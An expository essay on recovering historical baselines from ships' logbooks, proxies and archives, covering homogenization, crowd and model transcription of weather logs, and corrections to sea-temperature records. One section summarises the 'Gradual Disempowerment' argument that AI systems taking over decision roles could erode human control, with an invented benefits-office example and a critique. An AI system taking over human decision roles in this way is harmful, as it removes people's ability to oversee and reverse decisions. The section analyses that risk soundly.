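# Recovering lost baselines from archives, logbooks and proxy records

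## What a baseline is and how one is lost

A baseline is a documented earlier state against which people measure later change. A climatologist who calls a summer unusually hot is comparing it with earlier summers, and a conservationist who calls a turtle population depleted is comparing it with an earlier population. Such comparisons need a record of the earlier state, but often none exists, or the one that does measures something slightly different from what people measure now. Researchers in several fields have therefore learned to rebuild baselines from ships' logbooks, customs ledgers, tree rings, field notebooks and the memories of retired fishers.

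### The vocabulary

Meteorologists have precise terms for this work, and most of them apply in other fields. If a town has measured its temperature every day since 1900, the average for 1900 to 1930 can serve as its baseline. The past decade can then be described as, for example, one degree warmer than that baseline.

The town has no readings for 1750, so a researcher needs a proxy, which is something measurable, such as the width of tree rings, that stands in for a quantity nobody recorded. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Proxy climate record* applies the term mainly to natural structures of known age, such as ice, corals and trees, but also to historical documents. In practice people use whatever they can find. According to Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet’s Future*, marine ecologists in Hawaii have used restaurant menus from the early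 twentieth century onwards to work out how plentiful reef fish were.

Turning ring widths into temperatures takes calibration, which means fitting the relation between a proxy (or an instrument) and the quantity it stands for over a period when both are known. In the imaginary town, that period starts in 1900. The researcher matches each year's ring width with that year's thermometer readings, works out how much extra width goes with an extra degree, and applies the same rule to the rings from 1750. This assumes that the trees responded to warmth in 1750 as they did after 1900, which the researcher cannot confirm from the old rings alone.

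Metadata is information on who made a record, and how, where and when. *Guidelines on Climate Metadata and Homogenization* (Aguilar, Auer and colleagues, 2003), a manual for national weather services, asks station keepers to note even the height of a rain gauge's rim above the ground. Such details can be needed to interpret a record correctly. Russian temperature records tend to contain fewer readings below −40 °C before 1900 than after, which the manual attributes to mercury freezing in the thermometers. A reader with only the numbers might conclude that the old winters were milder.

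Homogenization is the adjustment of a long series so that changes in method do not appear as changes in the world. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes its aim as removing non-climatic factors from climate records. If the town's thermometer moved in 1950 from a paved yard to a lawn and the readings dropped by half a degree overnight, homogenization would lower all the earlier readings by half a degree. A sudden jump like that is fairly easy to spot, but slow drift is harder. Aguilar and colleagues reproduce a hundred-year wind record from a rural station in Canterbury, New Zealand, that was spoiled by gradual changes in the surroundings. A tree ten metres high gives measurable shelter from the wind a few hundred metres away, so trees growing near a station can gradually lower its wind readings.

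The best protection is an overlap period, in which the old and new methods run side by side so that observers can measure the difference between them. If the town had kept thermometers both in the yard and on the lawn for two years, researchers would not have to infer the half-degree difference from a jump in the series. WMO's *Guidelines on Homogenization* (2020) lists such parallel measurements among the prerequisites for homogenization. The overlap has to happen at the time of the change, before the old thermometer is removed.

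### Shifting baseline syndrome

People's sense of what is normal can drift, just as instruments can. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, published in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, Pauly (1995) observed that his fellow fisheries scientists tended to judge the size and species mix of a fish stock against what they had found at the start of their own careers. The stock shrank during those careers, and the next generation took the smaller stock as its natural state and measured change from there. Pauly called the result "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species". His term for this habit, shifting baseline syndrome, is now the usual name for the way a long decline goes unnoticed when each generation takes the conditions it first knew as normal.

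Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 20% during each generation of scientists. After five generations, about 33% of the original stock remains (0.8 multiplied by itself five times), yet no scientist has seen a loss of more than a fifth. Their measurements may all be accurate, but the later scientists underestimate the total loss because they start from an already depleted stock.

Undark recounts that Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old information seriously, including anecdotes and especially the stories of old fishers. The big changes had happened long ago, he wrote, and "all that we have to recall them are anecdotes". He was too pessimistic about the sources, since researchers have found a good deal besides anecdotes. But he seems to have been right about the habit itself, and not only among scientists. A 2018 review in *Frontiers in Ecology and the Environment*, which Undark summarises,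 found that members of the public also tend to assume that nature had always been as it was in their childhood.

Whether a population appears to have grown or declined can depend on when its records begin. McClenachan, Ferretti and Baum (2012), in *From archives to conservation*, compared counts of nesting sea turtles over long and short periods. Green turtles had declined by over 80% on beaches with more than a century of data, but had increased by nearly 30% on beaches with less than thirty years of data. Hawksbill turtles, which people hunted for their shell, had declined by an average of 91% in records spanning 52 to 107 years, but had increased by an average of 333% in records spanning 8 to 31 years.

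These are different beaches, so some of the gap may come from place rather than date. People may well have begun counting on many of the short-record beaches at about the time they began protecting them. The western bluefin tuna is a clearer case because it is one stock. Managers judge it against a target size estimated from past data. McClenachan and colleagues report that the stock is at 15% of its target if the data begin in 1970. If the data exclude the 1970s, when more young fish entered the fishery, the same stock exceeds its target.

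There is also no single correct date for a baseline. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which publishes the Red List of threatened species, faced this problem when designing a companion measure of recovery called the Green Status. Its task force first proposed one baseline year for every species, either 1500 (the start of European expansion) or 1750 (the start of industrialization). A later year offers more data, but people have done more damage by then. Other researchers objected that neither year means much in regions with a different history, and Undark reports that the task force decided to fit the date to each species and region where the data allow. The task force also stressed that a baseline is not a target. For example, lions lived in Greece until about 100 AD, but nobody proposes reintroducing them there.

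### Five points of loss

Shifting baselines would do less harm if the old records were always available. A record can fail at five points, which are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

A baseline can be lost because nobody recorded it. European fleets fished the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, from the sixteenth century, long before scientific monitoring began. Thurstan (2022), in *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, adds that people wrote down what interested them. Chart makers drew shallow coral reefs in fine detail because reefs endangered ships, while animals that no one ate or sold hardly appear in the records. A species that was already rare when written records began may be missing from them altogether. In that case even the oldest document gives a shifted baseline, and only proxies or archaeology can help recover the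 earlier one.

**A baseline can be lost when somebody destroys the record.** Fire is seldom the cause. Many offices follow retention schedules, which set how long they keep each type of record before destroying it or sending it to an archive. Updating a record can also destroy the earlier version by accident. Aguilar and colleagues advise weather stations to redraw the map of their surroundings every few years and archive the old maps. A station that kept only the latest map would have no record of how its surroundings had changed.

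**The record survives but nobody can use it.** McClenachan and colleagues describe historical sources that are in many languages, held in small archives without a catalogue, or buried in papers written for another purpose. Even when a page is legible, readers may need to know how its writer used words. Sophie Monsarrat, an ecologist who worked with five centuries of colonial writing on South African wildlife, had to know that British colonists who wrote "tiger" meant a leopard. In a milder version of the problem, people could use the record but choose not to. In 32% of assessments of North Atlantic fish stocks, the assessors dropped early data that previous assessments had included, discarding 24 years on average. They may have had technical reasons, since old data are often imprecise, but the effect on the assessment is much the same as if the data had been lost.

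Copying can distort the records behind a baseline. For example, a fraction of a degree can be written in minutes or as a decimal. A station at 51 degrees 30 minutes north is at 51.50 in decimal form, so a clerk who types 51.30 moves it about 22 kilometres south. A clerk who drops the minus sign from a southern latitude moves the station to the Northern Hemisphere. Aguilar and colleagues warn against both mistakes. Anyone who has the original page can correct such mistakes, which is a reason to keep originals after digitizing them.

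**Nobody can compare it with later records.** An earlier document can be intact, legible and accurate and still mislead, because later records count different things. Thurstan notes that official figures for fish landings may add or drop species as regulations and markets change. Suppose a harbour holds 130 fishing boats, but the port authority counts only the 100 that are longer than ten metres. Ten years later the harbour still holds 130 boats, and the authority now counts the 30 smaller ones too. Anyone comparing the two counts would wrongly conclude that the fleet had grown by 30%.

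Later readers would know of the change from a note, and they could work out its size from one year of counts made both ways. Without either, the wider definition can just as easily hide a loss. If the number of large boats had fallen from 100 to 70 while the 30 small ones stayed, the new count would have been 100, and the fleet would have seemed unchanged.

### Why the question arises for AI

The case for worrying about baselines in human decision-making rests largely on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and staff, for example, cannot ignore them entirely. If AI systems take over the work, that dependence weakens, and people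 also lose much of their ability to steer, because those who contribute less have less to bargain with. Losses in one system then spread to the others, as when firms that profit from automation use the money to influence law. This can happen without a sudden leap in AI capability or a plot by machines, because each firm or ministry hands over one more task when its rivals have done so. *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that these steps together could leave humans permanently unable to influence what happens to them.

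A shifting baseline hides small steps. In an invented example, an official at a benefits office reads each file, decides the claim and signs the letter. Some years later, an AI system reads each file and drafts a refusal, and the official signs forty letters an hour. The letters look identical, but the decision roles have changed. A decision role is the part that a person or a system plays in a decision: proposing, checking, deciding, signing or reversing. Passing such roles from people to an AI system is delegation to AI, and detecting it requires a record of who held each role before. Staff who remember will retire, and their successors will find the new arrangement normal. Kulveit and colleagues concede that measurement is hard partly because "we lack external reference points". One indicator they suggest is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. That figure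 would mean little without its value for earlier years, and it would have the port authority's problem as soon as somebody redefined "major".

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a serious doubt about the argument. He objects that its feedback runs only one way, with each loss of human influence making the next more likely as society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts, and he expects conflict and organised resistance to slow, redirect or perhaps reverse the process. The criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and cultures might restrain one another. They answer that such restraints can backfire. For example, a state that shares out the wealth from AI gains power over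 citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. But that answer concerns institutions and does little to show that people would fail to organise. The argument also rests on incentives and historical parallels rather than a measured decline in human influence, so it seems best to treat it as a possibility worth watching for.

A baseline is still necessary despite Jedlička's objection. He himself holds that people respond more to their interpretation of a situation than to the situation itself, and people who take the present division of work for granted see little to resist. If he is right that some decision roles will pass back from AI systems to people, the record should include those returns as well as the handovers to AI.

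## Weather observations in ships' logbooks

Officers on ships crossing the Pacific in the 1860s wrote down the weather several times a day, in the middle of an ocean that had no weather stations there. Most of what they wrote is still only on paper. *Weather Rescue at Sea* (Teleti, Hawkins and Wilkinson, 2026) estimates that several hundred thousand logbooks, and possibly millions, have yet to be photographed or transcribed. It also describes how volunteers recovered weather observations from 190 Royal Navy logbooks, in enough detail to follow a single reading from the ship to a climate dataset.

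### Taking the reading

Suppose an officer on HMS *Tribune* reads the barometer at eight in the morning on 10 August 1863. The barometer is a column of mercury, which should hang indoors near the middle of the ship, on pivoted rings that keep it upright as the ship rolls. The officer brings his eye level with the top of the mercury and reads the scale. He corrects the figure for temperature, because mercury expands when warm, which would make an uncorrected reading in the tropics too high. He writes the result in a table with an entry for every four hours.

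These rules come from a manual that the Admiralty issued in 1859, and the logbooks carried a printed summary of the most important ones. Nobody can now tell how closely a given officer followed them. Teleti and colleagues say that bad weather and poor instruments limited what observers could do, and that some adjusted their readings without careful calculation. The manual recommended readings at three and nine o'clock, morning and evening, but the logbook entries began at four in the morning.

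The time and place of a reading also need some interpretation. Officers wrote "12 a.m." for noon and "12 p.m." for midnight, the reverse of modern usage, so a reader who did not know this would mistake noon temperatures for midnight ones. They reset the ship's clock to local time at noon each day, so the times of other entries can be several minutes off. They worked out the ship's latitude and longitude only once a day, also at noon. In port they often wrote the place name instead of coordinates.

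### Why the logs survived

The Admiralty relied on its ships' logbooks for information about navigation and daily operations, and kept them for legal and insurance purposes. *Extracting Global Maritime Weather Data from New England Whaling and Portuguese Navy Logbooks* (Walker and Ummenhofer, 2023) describes whaling logs as the legal record of a voyage, which owners and captains also consulted when deciding where to hunt next. A researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Ship's logs have shaped our understanding of the sea* says that people "did not keep ship's logs to understand the sea", though others used them for that early on.

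The legal motive probably helped, because an officer who might have to account for a grounding or a lost cargo had a reason to fill in the log regularly, and his employer had a reason to store it. When predicting which of today's records of decisions will last, it seems sensible to look first at those kept in case of a dispute.

Many logbooks have been lost. Walker and Ummenhofer count about 15,000 documented American whaling voyages, and logbooks survive for roughly half of them. The Portuguese Navy's surviving logs begin in the 1760s because the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 destroyed the earlier ones.

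Some logs had a scientific purpose from the start. *Learning from the past to understand the future* (Allan, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes how the German Marine Observatory gave merchant captains special weather journals from 1868. In return for their observations, the captains received sailing instructions based on everyone's data, which gave them a practical reason to keep the journals. The observatory's successor now holds more than 37,000 weather logbooks.

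### Four volunteers and a vote

To turn the handwriting into numbers, Teleti and colleagues put photographs of the pages on Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research. More than 4,000 volunteers took part over 18 months, though the most active thousand did about 62% of the work. Each volunteer typed in one kind of observation at a time, such as pressure or air temperature. Four people transcribed each page for most variables, and six for wind.

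The team then compared the answers and accepted any value that a majority of the volunteers had typed. If there was no clear majority, it took the nearest or first value, but it left the entry blank if every answer differed. It also attached a confidence flag to each value, equal to the share of volunteers who typed it. If three out of four typed the same pressure for the *Tribune*, the flag is 0.75.

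Voting works very well if the volunteers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose each of the four volunteers gets 5% of entries wrong. All four are right on 81.5% of entries (0.95⁴) and exactly three are right on 17.1% (4 × 0.95³ × 0.05), so at least three are right on about 98.6%. On nearly all the rest, two are right and two are wrong, and the flag falls to 0.5, which warns the user. Three or more volunteers are wrong on only about one entry in 2,000.

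Illegible handwriting breaks the independence assumption. Suppose the officer's sevens look like ones, so every volunteer misreads the same 5% of entries. Each volunteer's error rate is unchanged, but the majority is now wrong 5% of the time, and the flag shows full confidence in every one of those errors. Adding more volunteers would not help, because they would misread the same sevens. A misread seven could turn a pressure of 29.77 inches of mercury into 29.17, making ordinary weather look like a storm. A check against typical values might well miss the mistake, since real storms can produce readings that low.

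Teleti and colleagues recognise this limit. They distinguish errors in reading the instrument, errors or illegibility in writing the figure down, and errors in typing it up, and say the majority rule readily corrects only the typing errors. High agreement between volunteers is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. EGU's *Historical Weather Data Rescue and Methodologies Focusing on Data-sparse Regions* (2026), a collection of conference abstracts, includes an Italian project called ReData in which two out of three volunteers agreed on about 99% of entries. The project then cut the volunteers per entry from three to two to save time. A disagreement between two volunteers can still reveal a typing error, but a vote cannot settle it, and both may misread an entry in the same way, as three may.

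Some ports have changed their names since the 1860s, and different ports share a name. With the volunteers' help, the team listed every name and spelling in the logs and assigned each a latitude and longitude, adding a country or region where a name was ambiguous. For ships at sea, the team describes filling gaps in the track by assuming that the ship moved steadily between known positions, but also states that the published data contain no interpolated positions. Only months after publication, the metadata are already unclear enough that anyone who needs exact positions would have to ask the team which statement is right.

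### What the Navy's readings added

The finished dataset has more than 255,000 records, mostly from 1863. Each includes a time, a position and weather observations such as pressure, temperature and wind. Such data naturally belong in the International Comprehensive Ocean-Atmosphere Data Set (ICOADS), the main collection of weather observations made at sea. ICOADS began in the 1980s, largely from punch cards, and its third release covers 1662 to 2014.

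Teleti and colleagues made the largest gain in pressure readings, recovering almost twice as many as ICOADS holds for the same period. The new dataset also has about 11,000 air temperature readings a month, compared with roughly 9,000 in ICOADS, but they cover less than 2% of the ocean, while those in ICOADS cover about 20%. The new pressure readings presumably also cover a small share of the ocean, because the barometers were on the same ships as the thermometers.

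Naval ships spent a lot of time in the same places. Around stopping points such as Bermuda and Madeira, the dataset has up to 200 observations a month in a single grid box, about as many as one ship would make if it stayed there all month. Many other boxes have less than one a month. Another year of readings from Madeira adds fairly little to a global baseline, whereas a few from the Sea of Japan or the South China Sea, where ICOADS has very little data, could matter a good deal. Teleti and colleagues conclude that a small, targeted project can greatly improve both the number and the coverage of old observations, but their figures support the claim about number much better than the claim about coverage.

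The published values are also raw, apart from a conversion to standard units. The team warns that the values are not yet comparable with ICOADS, and some variables need their own corrections, notably sea temperature, which crews measured in different ways.

### How a pressure reading corrects a weather model

Pressure readings from such collections can go into the 20th Century Reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. To make a reanalysis, researchers run a weather-forecasting model through past years and correct it with old observations as it goes. The result includes estimates for places where nobody was taking measurements.

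This reanalysis uses only surface pressure readings to correct its model of the atmosphere. Pressure works for this because a barometer responds to the weight of all the air above it, and because large-scale winds follow differences in pressure. Even scattered readings therefore narrow the range of possible winds between them.

Suppose the model forecasts a pressure of 1,000 hectopascals at the *Tribune*'s position, with a typical error of 3, while the logbook records 994, with a typical error of 2. The correction gives more weight to the figure with the smaller error. The weight on the reading is 3² / (3² + 2²), or about 0.69, so the estimate moves 69% of the way from the forecast to the reading, to about 995.8.

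The correction also changes the model's weather around the ship. The researchers run many slightly different forecasts side by side, and the differences between them show how uncertain the forecast is and which conditions tend to vary together. If the forecasts with lower pressure at the ship also have stronger winds to the south, a correction that lowers the pressure also strengthens those winds. The model then runs forward from the corrected state until the next batch of readings. A reading with the wrong position is worse than no reading, because it pulls the model towards a storm in the wrong place.

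Adding rescued pressure readings from British archives to a reanalysis substantially improved the reconstruction of Storm Ulysses, a severe windstorm of 1903, and the estimate of the risk from similar storms. Muheki, Vercruysse and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *MeteoSaver v1.0*.

### Other fleets

The Second World War closed the few trade routes across the Pacific, so merchant ships supplied far fewer weather observations. Naval regulations required the US Pacific Fleet to make them hourly, but its logbooks stayed classified for decades. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the US National Declassification Center released nearly 200,000 pages of wartime material in 2017, including many from the logs. Most pages still existed only on paper in the National Archives, and researchers had to photograph them with the archivists' help.

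The project that followed, Old Weather-WW2, covered 19 ships. Its 4,050 volunteers took about a year and a half to transcribe more than 28,000 images into about 630,000 records. In *Digitizing weather observations from World War II US naval ship logbooks*, Teleti, Hawkins and Wood (2024) checked the records by comparing those from ships that had sailed together in convoy. This is a better test than agreement between volunteers, because the ships had different instruments and log-keepers, so the same misreading is unlikely to affect both. They also compared the records with the 20th Century Reanalysis and found them to be of good quality. They hope the data will help explain an apparent warm spell in wartime sea temperatures.

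An earlier project paid professional typists to transcribe the Royal Navy's wartime logs. *Weather observations rescued from RN WW2 logs*, the project's own summary, puts the cost at about £1 million for 8.1 million observations, or 12 pence each, though it calls these figures very uncertain. The money ran out before the team reached 1940, so that year is missing. The team also left out ships that had stayed in British waters or the North Atlantic, where observations were already plentiful. *Approaches to transcription of weather observations*, a review of such projects, found that volunteers did about as well as large commercial operations and cost much less.

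For earlier centuries, much of the work is converting written descriptions into numbers. The Climatological Database for the World's Oceans (CLIWOC) ran from 2001 to 2003 and drew on Dutch, English, French and Spanish logs, mostly from 1750 to 1850. Few ships then carried weather instruments, but sailors had fairly standard terms for the wind. Researchers can match a "fresh breeze" or a "strong gale" to a number on the Beaufort scale, which grades wind force. Allan and colleagues give an older Danish example. On 14 December 1733, the log of a frigate bound for Copenhagen recorded a wind in which a ship could carry its topgallant sails, which they translate as force 3.

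Converting logbook wind descriptions into data is a form of calibration, and it works reasonably well. One project in the EGU abstracts converted descriptions from more than 200 American whaling logbooks into over 80,000 daily records. Its average and seasonal winds agreed well overall with those in reanalyses. This supports using the records for long-term averages, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate for any particular day.

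Denmark's logs go back further still, to the 1680s, partly because of a tax. Until 1857, ships had to pay to pass through the straits into the Baltic, and the king stationed warships there to enforce payment. The warships' crews sometimes recorded the weather at every stroke of the ship's bell, up to 48 times a day. *First results from ROPEWALK* (Stendel, Kronegh and Skov, 2025) describes a project to recover these and other Danish logs, which fill more than 750 metres of shelves. Scanning alone took 13 person-years and produced 2.1 million images. The series is nearly complete, with a gap during the Napoleonic Wars.

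### Can software read the logs?

At the pace of Weather Rescue at Sea, transcribing 100,000 logbooks would take almost 800 years. Software could speed this up, but Teleti and colleagues write that none can yet reliably transcribe handwritten logbook tables. In 2023, Walker and Ummenhofer judged that digital technology could not read whaling logs at all. Newer results cast some doubt on both judgements, although error rates vary a lot.

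Muheki and colleagues tested MeteoSaver, a free transcription program, on ten handwritten weather sheets from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It produced a value for at least 95% of the daily temperatures, but only 74% of its values matched a manual transcription. The typical error was only 0.3 °C, but the match rate is still well below what volunteers achieve.

Van der Schee, Whan and colleagues (2026), in *Using Multimodal LLMs for Digitising Handwritten Climate Records*, got better results from language models that accept images as well as text. After they discarded physically inconsistent values, such as a daily minimum temperature above that day's maximum, up to 97% of the remaining values were correct, but they recovered fewer readings. They also used the models' output to train a conventional text-recognition program, which raised its score on new pages from 19% to 81%.

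The strongest result for weather tables comes from *Robot Rainfall Rescue*, an undated experiment on British rainfall sheets that volunteers had already transcribed. It trained three small models on 1,000 of the 66,000 sheets and accepted a value when at least two agreed. This method recovered about 98% of the rainfall values correctly and produced a wrong value about 1% of the time, while human volunteers are right about 97% of the time.

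Models can share mistakes too. Before training, two or more of the three models gave the same wrong value in 5 to 10% of cases. The test also treated the volunteers' transcriptions as correct, so a misreading shared by models and volunteers would have counted as a success. Because of this problem, Pedersen and Wray (2026) report agreement rather than accuracy in *The American Medical Directory Panel*. Their software recovered about 97% of the records that people had typed from old directories of American doctors, but nobody knew how many errors the typists had made.

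For ordinary handwritten English, error rates are lower still. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a post by a historian who has built a transcription tool, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 1.33% of words wrong in a sample of about 10,000, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Gemini and two other models disagreed on about 4% of the text, and a person who checked only those words could correct 106 of Gemini's 139 errors. All three models made the other 33 errors in the same way, often by modernising an old spelling.

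That result may not carry over to a logbook. In a sentence, the surrounding words help a reader choose between two possible spellings, but in a column of pressures either 29.17 or 29.77 could be correct. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that models that rely on context can produce plausible text that the page does not support, and that a low overall error rate can hide this. In a weather log, the plausible guess for a faint figure would be close to its neighbours. Such guesses would pass most checks but smooth away the sudden falls in pressure that mark a storm.

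The most relevant test would be on ships' logs themselves. *Three centuries of weather observations on board of Danish ships* (Stendel, Kronegh and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROPEWALK has trained a machine-learning system on the printed tables in its logs, with Danish schoolchildren helping to check the output. The paper gives no error rate, and the data are not yet public.

Teleti and colleagues' doubt still seems fair for ships' logs, but it is too pessimistic for handwritten weather tables in general. Researchers could settle much of the question by training models on part of the 190 logbooks and testing them on the rest. They would also need experts to reread a sample of the original pages, including some where the models and volunteers agreed.

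Allan and colleagues estimate that US government logbooks from 1801 to 1941 hold at least 75.5 million hourly weather records. At that scale, an error rate of even 1% in the pressure values would mean about 755,000 errors. Random errors would largely cancel out in a long-term average, but misreading sevens as ones would always lower it.

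## Correcting sea temperatures taken by different methods

Two officers who measured the same water could log different temperatures because they used different equipment, and transcribing their logs doesn't correct for this. Chan (2021), in *Combining Statistical, Physical, and Historical Evidence to Improve Historical Sea-Surface Temperature Records*, puts these differences at roughly 0.1 to 1 °C, about as large as the changes climatologists are looking for. Global warming over the twentieth century came to less than 1 °C.

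### Buckets and engine intakes

Until the 1940s, most sailors measured the sea's temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. On deck, the water cooled as some of it evaporated in the wind, and it also lost heat to the air whenever the air was colder. The sun could warm the bucket on a calm summer afternoon, but averaged over the year and the globe, early bucket readings are about 0.4 °C too cold.

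Canvas insulates water less well than wood, so after three minutes on deck in typical weather, the water in a canvas bucket is about 0.5 °C colder than the water in a wooden one. Canvas buckets were more convenient, and sailors gradually switched to them from the late nineteenth century.

Crews on ships with engines also measured the temperature of the seawater drawn in for cooling. The intake is usually 5 to 15 metres down, where the water should be slightly cooler than at the surface, but engine heat warms it before it reaches the thermometer. Estimates of the resulting warm bias range from 0.1 to 0.5 °C. Intake readings first appear in the ICOADS collection in the 1930s, and most of the early ones come from American ships.

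Suppose the sea stays at 20 °C for twenty years, while buckets give readings of 19.6 °C and engine intakes give 20.3 °C. If buckets supply 90% of the readings at the start and 50% at the end, with intakes supplying the rest, the average rises from 19.67 °C to 19.95 °C, a false warming of 0.28 °C. A switch from wooden to canvas buckets similarly produces a false cooling.

Few logs name the method used, which makes the readings hard to correct. The UK Met Office, which produces the HadSST sea temperature datasets, had to assume that the share of canvas buckets rose linearly from 35% in 1880 to 100% in 1920, at the same rate everywhere. Chan points out that this treats all the bucket readings in a year as if one person had taken them with one bucket.

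### Comparing ships that were close together

Ships from different countries often measured nearby water at nearly the same time. Researchers can compare these readings to make up for the lack of a planned overlap period between different kinds of bucket. In *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming* (2019), Chan, Kent and colleagues used this method to investigate an odd pattern in sea temperatures from 1908 to 1941. On one standard estimate, the North Atlantic warmed by 0.82 °C and the northeast Pacific by 1.02 °C, while the northwest Pacific cooled by 0.39 °C. Climate models did not reproduce this pattern, and many researchers attributed it to slow natural swings in the oceans.

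The team sorted bucket readings into groups by country and by "deck", originally the deck of punch cards that held them. It then paired readings from different groups that were within 300 km and two days of each other, and subtracted the difference to be expected from location, season and time of day. It treated what remained in each pair as a sum:

difference = (offset of group A − offset of group B) + variation by region and five-year period + random error

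If British readings run 0.2 °C above Dutch ones, and Dutch ones 0.1 °C above Japanese ones, then British readings should run 0.3 °C above Japanese ones. The statistical model finds the offsets that best fit all the pairs together, so it can compare two fleets that rarely met by using other fleets that both did meet.

The 6.1 million pairs for 1908 to 1941 gave average offsets ranging from −0.3 to +0.6 °C. The offsets were statistically significant for 21 of the 46 groups, and six remained significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of groups.

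The pairs contain only differences, so adding half a degree to every reading would leave them unchanged. The model therefore has to set the average offset to zero. It can detect a fleet that disagrees with the others, but not an error that all the fleets share.

### The missing tenths

The largest correction in the Pacific was to the Kobe Collection, a set of Japanese ships' records that supplied most of the readings from the North Pacific before the Second World War. Its readings were on average 0.07 °C warmer than the general level up to 1930 but 0.28 °C colder from 1935 to 1941, a drop of 0.35 °C.

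Other researchers had already noticed that these readings looked cold, and the observatory that held the logs had defended them. In *The Collection of Historical Ships' Data in Kobe Marine Observatory*, Uwai and Komura went through the instructions printed on the old log sheets and questioned retired captains, officers and sailors, who remembered thickly painted canvas buckets. They found no change of practice in the 1930s and concluded that the readings were as reliable as those from any other period.

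Chan first suspected that the cold readings came from changes in the ships. Japanese warships grew quickly in the 1930s, and a bucket of seawater hauled up to a higher deck is exposed to stronger wind for longer. But a physical model of a cooling bucket gave an effect of less than 0.1 °C, and the cold readings continued until the 1960s, long after most of the big warships had sunk. Elizabeth Kent, a co-author of the 2019 paper who had worked on ICOADS for decades, then directed Chan to an online library of manuals for the punch cards. *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0* (Sandford and Rayner, 2026) quotes the relevant line from the manual for the 1930s cards: "1/10°C values are dropped and punched in whole °C".

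Dropping the tenths digit turned sailors' readings of 18.1 °C and 18.7 °C alike into 18 °C. If the digits from 0 to 9 are equally common, this lowers the average by (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9) / 10, or 0.45 °C. Rounding to the nearest degree would have changed the average little, because the errors would have mostly cancelled out. Chan and colleagues refined the estimate to 0.46 °C, using how often each digit occurs in the earlier Kobe records.

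The measured drop was smaller, at 0.35 ± 0.07 °C. The team suggests that other differences between the card decks may explain the gap. The sailors' reading habits could also have contributed. The instructions Uwai and Komura describe required a thermometer marked at least every half degree. A sailor who truncated readings to the half degree would lose 0.25 °C on average, so a mixture of habits could produce a drop between 0.25 and 0.45 °C. The mixture is only a guess, but truncation is clearly large enough to explain the drop.

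Uwai and Komura seem to have been right about the sailors. They had checked the buckets and the instructions, but the error came from the cards, which staff punched mostly in 1960 and 1961. It isn't clear who was responsible. Chan says the US Air Force was in charge of the work, but Uwai and Komura say it prepared only the cards for 1939 to 1943 and the Japan Meteorological Agency prepared the rest.

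Comparing sea temperatures with air temperatures taken on board at night is a common check, but it would have missed this error because the staff had also cut the tenths from the air temperatures. Recent datasets add a constant to the affected readings. The Met Office uses 0.45 °C, and the Japanese dataset COBE-SST3 uses 0.5 °C. This corrects the average but not the individual readings. The Japan Meteorological Agency microfilmed about 700,000 of the original sheets, so the tenths may still be recoverable.

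### What the corrections changed

The corrections raised the estimated rate of warming in the Pacific and lowered it in the Atlantic. The table gives the warming from 1908 to 1941 in °C, before and after Chan and colleagues removed the offsets between groups. Both columns include the standard corrections for buckets.

| Region | Before | After | Nearby land |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific | 0.31 | 0.55 | – |
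| North Atlantic | 0.85 | 0.65 | – |
| Northwest Pacific, off East Asia | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Northwest Atlantic, off the eastern US | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Part of the Atlantic change comes from a deck with no recorded country, whose readings were 0.22 °C too cold. It supplied 41% of North Atlantic readings from 1908 to 1912, under 1% during the First World War and 7% afterwards. As these cold readings became scarcer, the ocean appeared to warm. Another part comes from a German deck whose readings were 0.33 °C too warm between the wars, for unknown reasons.

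The corrections did not use land temperatures, so comparing the two is a fair test. Off East Asia, the corrected sea trend matches the land trend almost exactly, and the year-to-year correlation between sea and land temperatures rises from 0.67 to 0.85. Off the eastern United States, the correlation rises only from 0.65 to 0.71, and the sea still warms twice as fast as the land. The Pacific correction, which has a documented cause, therefore has much stronger support than the Atlantic one.

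The corrected record also has a wider margin of error on the global trend, 0.10 °C compared with 0.03 °C in HadSST3, the Met Office's dataset at the time. The older margin was too narrow because it left out errors shared by a whole fleet, which averaging does not remove.

The team does not appear to have adjusted the data to fit climate models, because the correction moved the warming of the oceans as a whole slightly further from the models. It rose from 0.51 to 0.56 °C, while the models give only 0.19 °C. The correction did bring the pattern of warming closer to the models, which show almost no gap between the Atlantic and Pacific. In the data, that gap fell from 0.54 to 0.10 °C.

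### The wartime warm anomaly

Many records show unusually warm seas from 1941 to 1945. Chan and Huybers (2021), in *Correcting Observational Biases in Sea Surface Temperature Observations Removes Anomalous Warmth*, measure this anomaly by comparing the average for those years with the average for the five years before and the five years after. The anomaly is 0.41 °C in the uncorrected data, 0.18 °C in bucket readings alone, and 0.08 °C in engine-intake readings alone.

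Neither method shows much warming by itself, so most of the anomaly must come from the change in the mix of methods. Readings known to come from buckets fell from 44% of the total in the surrounding years to 6% during the war, while those known to come from intakes rose from 25% to 50%. Among readings whose method is known, the intake share rose from about 36% to about 89%. Intakes read 0.52 °C warmer than buckets on average, so this change alone would add about 0.28 °C. This estimate is rough because the method is unknown for 44% of the wartime readings.

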